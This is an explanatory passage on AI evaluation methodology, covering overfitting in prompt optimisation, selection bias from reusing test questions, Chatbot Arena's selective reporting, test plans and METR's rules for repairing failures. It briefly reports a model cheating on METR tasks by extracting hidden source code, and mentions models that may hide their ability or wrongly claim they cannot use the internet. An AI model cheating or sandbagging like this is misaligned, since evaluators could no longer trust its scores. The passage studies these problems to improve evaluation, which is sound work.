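The most direct recent measurement comes from Mitra and Mahmud, who ran their optimiser on five benchmarks covering law, general knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and privacy, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini as solvers. For the 17 prompts that GPT-5 changed, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 points on test questions, so about 66% of the gain carried over to the test questions. The paper also reports 61%, which matches its numbers if all the MMLU subjects for one solver count as a single result.

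The average hides very different results:

| Task and solver | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Removing private details, GPT-4.1 Mini | 46.7% → 70.0% | 44.7% → 71.1% |
| Following instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini | 57.1% → 71.4% | 42.9% → 66.7% |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 76.0% → 96.0% | 71.4% → 73.5% |
| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% → 80.0% | 71.4% → 69.4% |
| Competition maths, GPT-4.1 Mini | 62.5% → 68.8% | 53.3% → 50.0% |

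The improved prompt for the instruction-following task had the model list every requirement, plan an answer and check it before replying. That advice suits almost any question of this type, and the full gain on the validation set carried over to the test set. For the hearsay task, GPT-5 wrote a six-step legal procedure that also sounds general. With this procedure, GPT-4.1 Mini got five more of the 25 validation questions right, but on the test set it corrected seven answers and got six wrong that had been right before.

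Further runs on the hearsay task confirm the problem. Mitra and Mahmud continued tuning from the same first rewrite ten times, five with feedback on which answers the last change had fixed or broken and five without. On average, validation accuracy rose by 4.8 points with the feedback and 2.4 without it, but test accuracy fell by more than five points in both cases. An evaluator who looked only at the validation scores would have concluded that tuning had helped.

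Copied questions probably didn't cause these losses, since Mitra and Mahmud had searched the prompts for copied text and found only stock phrases. Another possible cause is that keeping the highest of several noisy scores favours lucky ones. However, eight of the 17 runs returned the last version of the prompt regardless of its score, and their average gains still fell from 7.8 points on validation to 3.4 on the test. This suggests that picking the best round wasn't the main cause, although all eight runs used GPT-4o-mini, so the comparison isn't clean.

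Peng and colleagues also found a large gap at an earlier stage of tuning. When they used TextGrad on GSM8K, training and validation accuracy differed by about ten percentage points at the best point of the run.

### A large loss and an apparent lack of one

Singh's results look far worse. On the hard maths problems, prompts from Singh's own version of GEPA scored an average of 34.0% over five runs, compared with 62.4% for the starting prompt. The optimiser had 30 training questions, and Singh measured the results on 50 others. Singh attributes the 28.4-point drop to overfitting, because a few similar failures can dominate the feedback from so few questions.

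This explanation is open to doubt because overfitting should have raised the training score sharply. In the one run Singh describes in detail, the score rose only from 33.3% to 40.0%, or from 10 correct answers to 12 out of 30. The starting prompt also scored 33.3% on the training questions but 62.4% on the test questions. If the two sets were equally difficult, a gap that large would occur only about 1% of the time. The training questions may have been harder, or the program may have marked answers differently during tuning. Singh doesn't explain the gap, and flags some of the other training scores as impossible with 30 questions.

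A small training set can't fully explain the collapse either. On a set of logic puzzles, also with 30 training questions, the optimised prompts scored 79.2%, the same as the starting prompt. On maths problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the solver and only 12 training questions, the optimised prompts scored 71.1%, close to the starting prompt's score of about 70%. An optimiser can do serious damage, but the collapse happened in one of only three settings, which is too few to tell how often to expect it.

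A validation split would have prevented the damage, whatever its cause. Singh describes no separate set for choosing between the original prompt and the rewritten ones. If an evaluator had tested the original and a rewritten prompt on 50 fresh validation questions and the scores had been close to 62% and 34%, the evaluator would almost certainly have kept the original.

By contrast, Murin's study of discharge notes seems to show no loss. The median Cohen's kappa between the three prompts was 0.70 on both the 150 notes used for tuning and 150 holdout notes. Kappa is 1 when two sets of labels agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

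This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody labelled the notes by hand and three prompts can agree on a wrong answer. Murin tuned only one of the three prompts, so one of the three pairs contained no tuned prompt. Tuning reduced the disagreements it targeted from 547 to 75 on the tuning notes. The same count for the holdout notes would have been the best test of overfitting, but Murin reports only the overall median, which a few overfitted fields would hardly change.

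### Why the results differ

The number of tuning questions accounts for some of the variation. Mitra and Mahmud's validation sets had 14 to 32 questions. In a set of 25, each answer is worth four points, and at 70% accuracy the margin of error is about ±18 points, compared with ±5.4 for a set of 280. A larger set also makes it harder to raise the score with rules that each fix one or two questions. When Microsoft researchers built Medprompt using 80% of each medical benchmark, they found no noticeable loss on the remaining 20%.

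Results also depend on how much room there is for improvement, and what kind of fault is holding the model back:

| Source and task | Tuning questions | Change during tuning | Change on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra and Mahmud, MMLU subjects | 50 | +2.9 points | +2.6 points |
| Mitra and Mahmud, other benchmarks | 40–90 | +15.0 points | +8.9 points |
| Singh, logic puzzles | 30 | not given | no change |
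| Singh, maths problems | 30 | +6.7 points (one run) | −28.4 points |

On MMLU, the solvers already scored 75–81% on average, and most of the errors probably came from gaps in knowledge that no instruction could fill. The optimiser gained little there, so there was little gain to lose on new questions. The other benchmarks left more room for improvement. An added instruction should also help on new questions if it supplies something the model needs on nearly every question, such as a reminder to check its answer against the requirements. If the remaining errors have many unrelated causes, as they may in hearsay cases, each new instruction is likely to address only a few of them.

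Longer prompts may also lose more of their validation gain on the test split, because they have more room for special cases. In the hearsay experiments, the instruction grew from one sentence to six detailed steps.

None of these studies used as many as 280 validation questions with a multiple-choice test, so the evaluator in the running example can't use them to estimate the size of the loss. Almost all of a gain from fixing the answer format should remain, but the nine extra answers from run 4 are much less certain.

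### Prompts that fail on harder questions

A prompt can work well on new questions of the same kind as those it was tuned on but fail on other kinds. Fu and colleagues call this "prompt distributional overfitting". If a model miscounts the vegetables in a list, an optimiser might add a rule about how to classify tomatoes, which helps only when tomatoes appear. A rule to list every item before counting would help with any list.

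They tested this on puzzles where the model works out the order of several objects from clues, and on puzzles where it tracks objects as people swap them. The optimisers tuned prompts on puzzles with three objects, using 50 questions for training and 100 for validation. The researchers then tried the prompts on puzzles with five and seven objects.

| | Starting prompt | TextGrad | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|
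| Final length in tokens | 41 | 351 | 160 |
| New three-object puzzles, ordering | 91.0% | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| New three-object puzzles, tracking | 84.5% | 89.8% | 86.0% |
| Seven-object puzzles, both types | 42.0% | 39.8% | 47.0% |

TextGrad's prompts did better than the starting prompt on new three-object puzzles and slightly worse on seven-object ones. Neither a validation split nor a test split made up of three-object puzzles could have shown the worse result on seven-object puzzles.

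TextReg tries to prevent the problem by having a language model classify each proposed correction as a general rule, a patch for a particular case or a matter of style, and keeping only the general rules. It also asks for a more compact prompt if the length grows by more than 20% in one step. The resulting prompt scored about two points lower than TextGrad's on new three-object puzzles but seven points higher on seven-object ones. Brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement, because a third program, REVOLVE, produced even shorter prompts of 131 tokens and scored only 43.9% on the seven-object puzzles.

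The model changed as well as the questions. The optimisers tuned the prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, but the seven-object scores in the table come from two other models. When Fu and colleagues used Llama-3-8B for both tuning and testing, TextGrad's prompt scored 47.6% on seven-object tracking puzzles. With the same Llama model, the prompt tuned on Qwen scored 38.0% and a plain step-by-step prompt scored 36.5%. In this case, the tuned prompt helped considerably on harder puzzles as long as the model stayed the same. At least some of the loss in the table therefore comes from moving a prompt between models, which is a good reason to tune again for each model in a comparison.

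If people will only ask the model questions like those in the benchmark, the narrower prompt may be better. If the score is meant to measure performance on harder or less familiar questions too, the evaluator needs some of those in the validation split and a separate set for the final test. In the running example, the evaluator could reserve 40 of the 280 validation questions for the hardest topics, avoid using failures on them to rewrite the prompt, and reject any change that raises the main score but lowers the score on those 40. With so few questions, only a large drop would be distinguishable from noise, but a rewrite as harmful as the one in Singh's maths experiment would be easy to see.

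## Why choosing the best result on the test questions misleads

An evaluator who runs several prompts on the 100 test questions and reports the best result can report a score that is too high, even if no prompt contains a test answer. This error, called selection bias, comes from treating the highest of several noisy scores as if it were the only one.

### The best of 20 equal prompts

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts, and the model answers 60% of unseen questions correctly with each of them. On 100 test questions, the standard error is 4.9 points, so some prompts will score about 55% and others about 65% by luck. If the 20 scores are independent and roughly normally distributed, the highest will average 1.87 standard errors above 60%, which is about 69% (60 + 1.87 × 4.9). But with the chosen prompt, the model will still answer 60% of new questions correctly.

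The confidence interval does little to reveal the overestimate from choosing the best prompt. The whole 95% interval has about a 2.5% chance of lying above the true 60% for one prompt chosen in advance, but about a 40% chance for the best of 20.

Scores from real prompts are more correlated than this example assumes, because every prompt is tested on the same questions. If the test happens to contain many easy questions, all 20 scores rise together. This shared luck doesn't add to the gain from picking the best score. If the correlation between scores is 0.5, half the variance is shared. The other half has a standard deviation of √0.5 × 4.9, or about 3.5 points, so picking the best of the 20 scores inflates the result by an average of 1.87 times that, or about 6.5 points.

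| Prompts compared | Average inflation, no correlation | Average inflation, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 5.7 points | 4.0 points |
| 20 | 9.1 points | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 12.3 points | 8.7 points |

If two prompts are each 60% accurate and their results have a correlation of 0.5, they are both right or both wrong on 76% of the questions. Prompts that differ by a single line may agree more often. In the invented tuning log, adding the instruction to work through calculations changed the result on only 25 of 280 questions, a correlation of about 0.8. If 20 prompts were that similar, the best one would score about four points too high.

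Some prompts are better than others, so part of the winner's lead may be real. Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 prompts average 60% with a standard deviation of three points, and the errors in their test scores are independent. The prompt with the best test score then averages about 71% on the test and 63% on new questions. The evaluator was right to choose it, since it beats the average prompt by about three points on new questions, but reporting 71% overstates its accuracy by about eight points.

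### How large the error can be

Nine points is the average inflation for 20 equal prompts with unrelated errors. The worst-case limit for a list of prompts fixed in advance assumes neither. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give a version that covers errors in both directions. For one prompt, the chance that its score on n questions misses its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). For k prompts, the chance that at least one of them misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this total equal to δ and solving for ε gives

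ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n ).

With k = 20, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 18 points. It is twice the average inflation because it has to hold in 95% of tests, for prompts of any accuracy and any correlation. It grows slowly with the number of prompts, reaching 23 points for 1,000 prompts.

If the evaluator can write any prompt of b bits, there are 2^b candidates, so b·ln 2, or about 0.69b, replaces ln k. A prompt that lists the answers to all 100 test questions needs 200 bits, two for each answer. At that length, the limit is 84 points, so even a perfect test score would guarantee only 16% on new questions, less than the 25% a model would get by guessing.

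One of those 2^200 prompts is the answer key itself. An evaluator who tried them all and kept the best would end up with the key in the prompt. Choosing the best of 20 prompts is a milder form of the same mistake. It can add at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about the test answers to the prompt, compared with 200 bits for the full key.

200 bits of plain text is only 25 characters. The harmless instruction "Read all four options first" is longer than that, so length alone doesn't reliably show whether a prompt has overfitted.

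### Bounds for optimised prompts

Akinwande and colleagues get tighter limits by using a language model to count the bits. An ordinary phrase is probable, so it takes far fewer bits than an arbitrary string of letters such as an answer key.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Their software built prompts one word at a time, adding whichever word most reduced the error. With the full training set, the resulting prompts had an error rate of 2.8% on new pictures. The limit based on length guaranteed an error rate of at most 12.8%, and the one based on probability at most 6.3%.

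The results were much worse with only 20 pictures per category. The error rate was 2.0% on the pictures used for tuning and 13.8% on new ones. The probability-based limit was 63.4%. The length-based limit was 167.5%, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced some of the correct labels with random ones. The prompts couldn't fit the random labels, and accuracy fell on both the tuning pictures and new ones. This result is less reassuring for language models, because their prompts can include the answers to individual questions, while an image classifier's prompt has only a few words to describe a whole category.

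*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* applies the approach to classifying online comments as hate speech or not with the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash. The optimiser used only 150 to 300 examples. In one run it searched for the prompt with the highest accuracy, and in another for the one with the lowest guaranteed error. The guarantees hold with 90% probability.

| Goal of the optimiser | Error on tuning comments | Error on new comments | Guaranteed maximum error |
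|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 8.7% | 14.1% | 163% |
| Lowest guaranteed error | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |

The first run produced a 30-word question listing race, religion and other characteristics, and the second produced "Is this hate speech?" The researchers measured each prompt's probability after a sentence describing the task. At those probabilities, encoding the long prompt takes about 120 bits and the short one about 25. The short prompt had a lower error on new comments, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

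The researchers acknowledge that a guarantee of 46.8% is too weak to be useful by itself. Even a small test split gives a much tighter estimate. If a prompt has an error rate of 11% on 100 fresh questions, the usual 95% interval runs from about 5% to 17%, regardless of the prompt's length or how the evaluator found it.

More data also can't remove every source of error. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) proves a bound that separates the error from having too few examples, which shrinks as the number of examples grows, from the error that remains when a prompt fails to convey the task or the model can't express the right answer.

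### When each score guides the next attempt

The 18-point limit for 20 prompts doesn't apply if the evaluator writes each new prompt after seeing how the last one scored, which statisticians call adaptive reuse of the test. A score on 100 questions can take 101 values, and the evaluator might write a different prompt after each, so there are 101^19 prompts the evaluator could have reached by the 20th attempt. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses this count in its analysis. With that many possible prompts, the limit rises from 18 points to 68.

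Blum and Hardt describe a way to exploit this feedback without knowing the subject. Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions and its organisers reveal only each answer sheet's total score.

1. Fill in 100 answer sheets by tossing a coin for every question, and submit them all.
2. Keep the sheets that score above 50%. There will be about 46 of them, with an average score of about 54%.
3. Make a new sheet that gives, for each question, the answer found on most of the kept sheets.
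4. Submit the new sheet. On average it will score about 72%.

Each kept sheet is right on slightly more than half the questions, and a majority vote among 46 of them turns these small advantages into a large one. Choosing the best of the 100 sheets would have given about 63%. With 400 sheets, the vote scores about 88% and the best single sheet only 65%. The vote's inflation grows roughly in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of sheets and n the number of questions, until the score approaches 100%. Coin tosses would still get only half of any new questions right.

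An evaluator can do much the same thing with prompts by accident. Suppose someone has 100 ideas for an extra line in the prompt, none of which helps in general, though each changes a few answers. The evaluator tries each line on the 100 test questions, keeps the ones that raise the score and combines them. This selects lines that happened to help on those questions, even though each step looks like sensible engineering.

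Even a large test set can give a misleading score if the analyst uses it to make enough choices. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation in which each record had 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label, so no method could predict the label more than 50% of the time. The simulated analyst had 10,000 records for training and another 10,000 as a holdout. The analyst chose 500 attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets and combined them into one classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the attributes.

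Their remedy is software that controls the analyst's access to the holdout. If the training and holdout scores are close, it reports only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the holdout score with random noise added. In the same experiment, this prevented the overfitting.

Blum and Hardt propose a simpler remedy, the Ladder, in which a leaderboard releases a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. A participant would then learn nothing from most of the coin-toss sheets. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that participants can overfit the Ladder severely when the sample is small, so it may offer little protection for a test of 100 questions.

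### Evidence that reuse does less harm than feared

In practice, researchers have reused some famous test sets for years with surprisingly little overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks on which researchers had been tuning image classifiers for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could.

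Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance couldn't explain drops this large, since the new ImageNet set had 10,000 images and a margin of error of about one point. Either the models had overfitted the old test images, or the new images were harder.

Recht and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing older and newer models. The newer models followed more years of tuning on the same test images, so overfitting should have affected them more, but their scores generally fell less. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the oldest methods fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. On ImageNet, each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The researchers could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only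 the easiest new images. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reusing the old test images had caused little overfitting.

Results from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, support the same conclusion. Kaggle shows participants their scores on one part of the test data and uses another part for the final ranking. According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), Roelofs and colleagues found in 2019 that the public scores predicted the final ranking remarkably well, even in contests with thousands of teams. The 2025 paper calls this result deeply surprising.

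Mania and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, which would reduce the inflation in the example of 20 equal prompts from nine points to about six.

The paper also reviews two explanations from other researchers. One is that participants who only check whether a new model beats their best one are in effect using the Ladder. The other is that overfitting may be harder when a question has many possible answers. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so a benchmark with four options per question has much less of this protection.

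The size of the test matters even more. Mania and colleagues used 50,000 ImageNet images, on which the standard error is about 0.2 points. The best of 20 equally good models would score only about 0.4 points too high, even if their errors were independent. The researchers calculated that a test that large can measure over 250,000 models to within one point, as long as nobody designs the models after seeing the scores, but none of these figures apply to a test of 100 questions.

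A ranking is also easier to preserve than a score. The ImageNet models stayed in nearly the same order even though each lost more than ten points. A stable ranking is enough for choosing a model, but a capability evaluation usually has to measure how much a model can do.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) identifies several competitions with large gaps between public and final scores. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson in physics data, in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to improve its public score. The team finished first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the final one.

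Some tests are small and heavily reused. By 2024, ARC Prize, which runs a contest in solving visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that the organisers acknowledged a real risk of overfitting, even though participants never saw the tasks.

### Selective reporting on Chatbot Arena

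Chatbot Arena uses visitors' votes to rate and rank language models. Visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many private versions of a model there and published only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

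The researchers submitted the same model twice under different names to measure the effect of luck. One copy was rated 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* attributes the difference to ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlap. This is right, since two identical models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But a company that publishes only its highest rating benefits from this noise. If Meta's 27 versions had been identical, with margins of error as wide as those of the two copies (about ±21 points), the best rating would have been about 21 points too high on average.

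The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect in practice. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while their main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated models vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

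LMArena also argues that finding the best version is a legitimate use of the site. The researchers' second experiment partly supports this. They submitted two versions of a larger model, which got ratings of 1097 and 1059. That gap is larger than noise would usually produce, so the higher-rated version probably was better at pleasing voters. As with the 20 prompts, the version with the highest rating can be a good choice even if that rating is too high.

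Private testing also gives companies more of the visitors' questions to train on. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the prompts when they had one version on the site and 19.4% when they had three. When they trained a model on data that was 70% from Arena, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by a language model, so the experiment doesn't show that ratings from human voters would rise as much.

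LMArena first responded on social media that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, replied that this missed the main point, because a company could still test dozens of models and release the one with the highest score.

LMArena's stronger argument is that the bias fades after release because new visitors keep voting, and their votes work like a fresh test split. The operators said they would mark a model's rating as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. A fixed benchmark gets no new data to correct the bias. If an evaluator picks the best of 20 prompts on 100 test questions and runs the winner again on the same questions, its score will still include most of the luck that made it win.

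## Running the final test once

After freezing the configuration, the evaluator runs it on the 100 test questions and reports the score, whatever it is. If the evaluator then changes the prompt and runs the questions again, the second score is a validation score, because the evaluator has used the test questions to help choose the prompt.

### Writing the plan

A frozen configuration leaves several decisions open, and each can move the score. The evaluator should make them in writing before opening the test file. For the running example, the plan might look like this:

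| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Prompt from run 4 of the tuning log, with the model version, provider, settings and marking code |
| Questions | The saved list of 100 |
| Attempts | Five per question, all of which count |
| Metric | Share of correct attempts |
| Refusals and unreadable replies | Wrong, with the number of each in the report |
| Server errors | Repeat the attempt |
| Exclusions | Questions with a wrong answer key, judged by someone who hasn't seen the model's answers |
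| Report | The score, its 95% interval, and every exclusion and rerun |

The plan includes the provider because two companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, as the International Network warns. The Network also considers it good practice to preregister, which means agreeing on the approach before collecting any data. For AI evaluations, this includes reviewing draft reports of the results before anyone sets up the model. Drafting a report with blanks for the numbers is a good way to find decisions that nobody has made yet.

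The Network recommends small runs before the full one. In the running example, the evaluator can first run the final script on 20 validation questions. If the script loses replies or misreads letters, the evaluator finds out without using up a test question.

The rules for awkward cases can matter more than any setting. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate is 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

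METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so METR had a rule before it saw the results. Without one, an evaluator could have chosen between estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20. METR still doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

### Several attempts at each question

Five attempts at each question still make up one test, as long as the plan says five and explains how to combine them. Suppose the model is right nine times in ten on some questions and one time in ten on the others, and averages 60%. The same replies can then produce three different scores:

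| Scoring rule | The model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct attempts | 60% | 25% |
| More than half of the five attempts are correct | 62% | 10% |
| At least one of the five attempts is correct | 78% | 76% |

The last rule, often called pass@5, is almost useless for four-choice questions because guessing does nearly as well as the model. It makes more sense for code, because someone attacking a computer system can try five programs and keep the one that works. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends allowing many attempts when they are relevant to the threat.

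Averaging five attempts also narrows the margin of error on 100 questions, in this example from ±9.6 points to about ±8.0. Reporting only the best of five full test runs would be a mistake, even with an identical configuration each time, because it inflates the score, here to about 63.5% on average.

The number of attempts per task varies between organisations. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* used ten attempts for each combination of nine models and 71 cybersecurity tasks, or 6,390 in total. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the visual puzzles mentioned earlier, uses a single run.

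A planned test can also include several configurations if the evaluator reports all of them. ARC Prize often tests a model at several levels of reasoning effort, and says so when it leaves one out. For its newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, it may use two scaffolds, one of which has features the model's developer designed. It publishes the two sets of results separately, so readers see both scores and not just the higher one.

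Adding attempts until the result looks right makes a wrong result more likely. If the evaluator checks an ordinary 95% interval after each of five equal batches of results, the chance that at least one of the intervals misses the true value is about 14%, not 5%. METR's example protocol covers a developer who needs to show that a model is below a danger threshold, but whose interval still includes the threshold. The developer may rerun all the tasks until the interval is below the threshold, but only with a correction for stopping early. Otherwise the developer must treat the model as above the threshold. One simple correction is to set a limit of five rounds in advance and use a 99% interval at each.

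### What the evaluator may repair afterwards

Something usually goes wrong during a long run, and a score affected by broken software doesn't measure what the model can do. But an evaluator who is free to repair anything can also use repairs to raise the score. METR's 2024 guidelines sort failures into three classes, which are meant to separate legitimate repairs from the rest.

A spurious failure has little to do with the model's ability and has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Bugs always count as spurious failures. Suppose the plan allows replies of 2,000 tokens, but someone typed 200, and 12 replies end before the model gives its letter. METR lets the evaluator fix the problem and rerun the task, patch the failure and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. For four-choice questions, rerunning is the best option, because the model would probably have got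 some of the 12 wrong even with the correct limit.

The evaluator should rerun all 100 questions, since the wrong limit applied to every reply. Rerunning only the questions the model got wrong would give it a second chance at those alone. With the mix of questions described above and one attempt at each, this would raise the expected score from 60% to 69% even if the evaluator had fixed nothing.

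If the model picks the wrong option in a physics question because it confuses mass with weight, that is a real failure with no obvious fix. The evaluator could have tried to improve the model's physics during tuning, but at test time the answer stays wrong.

In a trade-off, the obvious fix helps on some questions but may hurt on others. Suppose the model checks every step of a long calculation and reaches the planned 2,000-token limit before answering. Telling it to check less would rescue those questions but might cause careless mistakes on others. METR suggests either treating trade-offs as spurious and patching them, or working on them during tuning and then leaving whatever failures remain in the test. In the running example, the evaluator should choose one of these options after seeing the problem on the validation questions, and write the choice into the plan.

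Bad habits, such as wrongly claiming to be unable to use the internet, are harder to classify. METR calls a habit spurious if it recurs, mostly errs in the same direction, and could be spotted and corrected by an attentive person with no expertise in the subject. METR also treats ethical refusals as spurious, whereas the plan above counts them as wrong. The plan's rule suits a customer who will use the model unmodified, while METR's suits an evaluator worried that someone will steal the model and train the refusals away.

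The rules for successes are stricter. A bug can also make a wrong answer score as correct, but a developer who wants a low score on a danger test could dismiss many successes as flukes. METR therefore recommends changing and rerunning a task the model passed only if there is a clear bug in the code, or if people who try the task again find it much easier than before. It also says researchers shouldn't use their discretion over exclusions and reruns to lower the total score. It considers a large drop after such changes evidence of gaming.

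### How METR's scheme worked in practice

METR hadn't confirmed by experiment that its three kinds of failure were natural groups or behaved as it expected. Its guide to evaluating autonomy also says the method takes a lot of labour and can err in either direction if evaluators misclassify failures.

METR applied the scheme in its preliminary evaluation of GPT-4o. Trained annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classed 78 of these mistakes (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and six (4%) as trade-offs. It then tried to repair ten failed runs in which the agent had jumped to an unsupported conclusion. Researchers rewound each run to that point and sampled new actions until one avoided the fault. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Half of the others failed because the agent began repeating itself.

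METR took this as extra evidence that better elicitation could overcome some of the failures. The experiment doesn't show how much the patch itself helped, because some of the ten might have succeeded on a second try anyway, and METR describes no comparison with reruns without the patch.

The choice of repair affects the score. Suppose the model in the running example fails 40 of the 100 questions and the evaluator classes 51% of those failures as spurious. Counting all the spurious failures as successes raises the score from 60% to about 80%. If repairs work four times in ten, as they did for GPT-4o, the score rises to only about 68%, which is 12 points lower for the same set of failures.

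METR now seems to rely more on fixing problems before the test. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it chooses a scaffold and addresses spurious failures on a small development set, then moves to a larger, separate test set. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but METR often has to restart some because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Software and people then check the runs for cheating, and several reviewers settle any changes to the scores. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

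The November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is one example of how METR handles repairs. OpenAI warned during the evaluation that a bug might have affected the model, and METR based its main results on data it collected after the warning. When METR reviewed failed runs, it found seven tasks that were ambiguous or needed tools the agent didn't have. Excluding them raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

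METR kept the lower figure as its headline result and reported the higher one as a check. It called the exclusion "a highly biased procedure" because METR had investigated only failures. The same exclusions raised GPT-5's time horizon by a similar proportion, about 28%, so they hardly changed the comparison between the two models.

### How far the International Network agrees

The International Network tells evaluators not to look at the evaluation set during tuning. METR's scheme is consistent with this rule because evaluators read test failures, and sometimes correct them, after the final test has been run. The Network also recommends reading transcripts at that stage, especially those of failed runs, and deciding whether any problems justify rerunning the affected parts. It asks evaluators to record what they did.

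Both therefore forbid using test questions to improve the prompt, and both allow evaluators to fix bugs. They disagree about the model's own recurring mistakes. METR corrects them to estimate what the model could do after moderate further elicitation. The Network has no comparable rule for raising the final score, and suggests addressing patterns of failure in later versions of the protocol. Anyone who does that needs new questions for the next test.

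An evaluator can satisfy both by listing the permitted repairs in advance and reporting the score with and without them. A repair should also make sense without reference to what any question is about. Correcting a token limit passes this check, but adding a reminder that mass isn't weight does not.

### Erring high in safety evaluations

In a test for dangerous abilities, too low a score is the worse mistake, because it may lead the developer to release the model without safeguards, while too high a score may only lead to some unnecessary precautions. UK AISI describes avoiding underestimation as a key priority. Someone might conclude that tuning on the test questions is harmless in a safety evaluation, because it raises the score and too high a score is the safer error.

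A low score can be some evidence of a limit on a model's ability, even after the evaluator has used the test questions to improve the prompt. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model answers 75% of a set of hazardous chemistry questions correctly. The evaluator reads the model's failures on the 100 test questions and adds hints to the prompt, but the model still scores only 50%. The hints should have raised the score, so the model's accuracy on new questions with this prompt is probably no higher than 50%. This evidence is weaker if the software may still have a bug or the model may be hiding its ability, because hints might not fix either problem.

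Now suppose the score is 80%. A model could get this score by answering 80% of new questions correctly, or by answering only 50% correctly if the hints gave away 60 of the 100 answers. The evaluator can't tell which happened. If the prompt contained all 100 answers, any model that can copy would reach the threshold, so the developer could just as well skip the test and add safeguards to every model.

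False alarms are also harmful. METR intends its example protocol as a conservative early warning, and says that developers who cross a threshold should often pause and develop better tests. It also warns that they may then face intense pressure to construct new tests that give the result they want. An inflated score would put developers in that situation unnecessarily, and people who have seen several false alarms may ignore a real one.

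It is better to get a clean score and then add a safety margin openly. Suppose the model scores 60% on the 100 test questions with one attempt at each. The upper end of the 95% interval is 69.6%. If the developer adds ten points for better prompts that others might find, the total is 79.6%, and the model gets the safeguards. Readers can see how much of the total comes from the test and can dispute the ten points added to it. METR's protocol similarly has the evaluator adjust the measured score for further training or elicitation before comparing it with a threshold.

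A deliberate overestimate can still be useful if the evaluator labels it as one. When evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched, on each task, whichever real agent had done best on that task. METR explained that the result, about 10 hours, was biased upward because it used the luckiest agent on each task. It used the figure to check how long a time horizon its tasks could measure, not to describe any model.

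An evaluator can also decline to set an upper limit on a model's capabilities. When METR tested OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, the models didn't outperform the best public model METR had evaluated, but METR said that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". That statement is more useful to a developer deciding on safeguards than a high score inflated by an unknown amount.

### After a disappointing result

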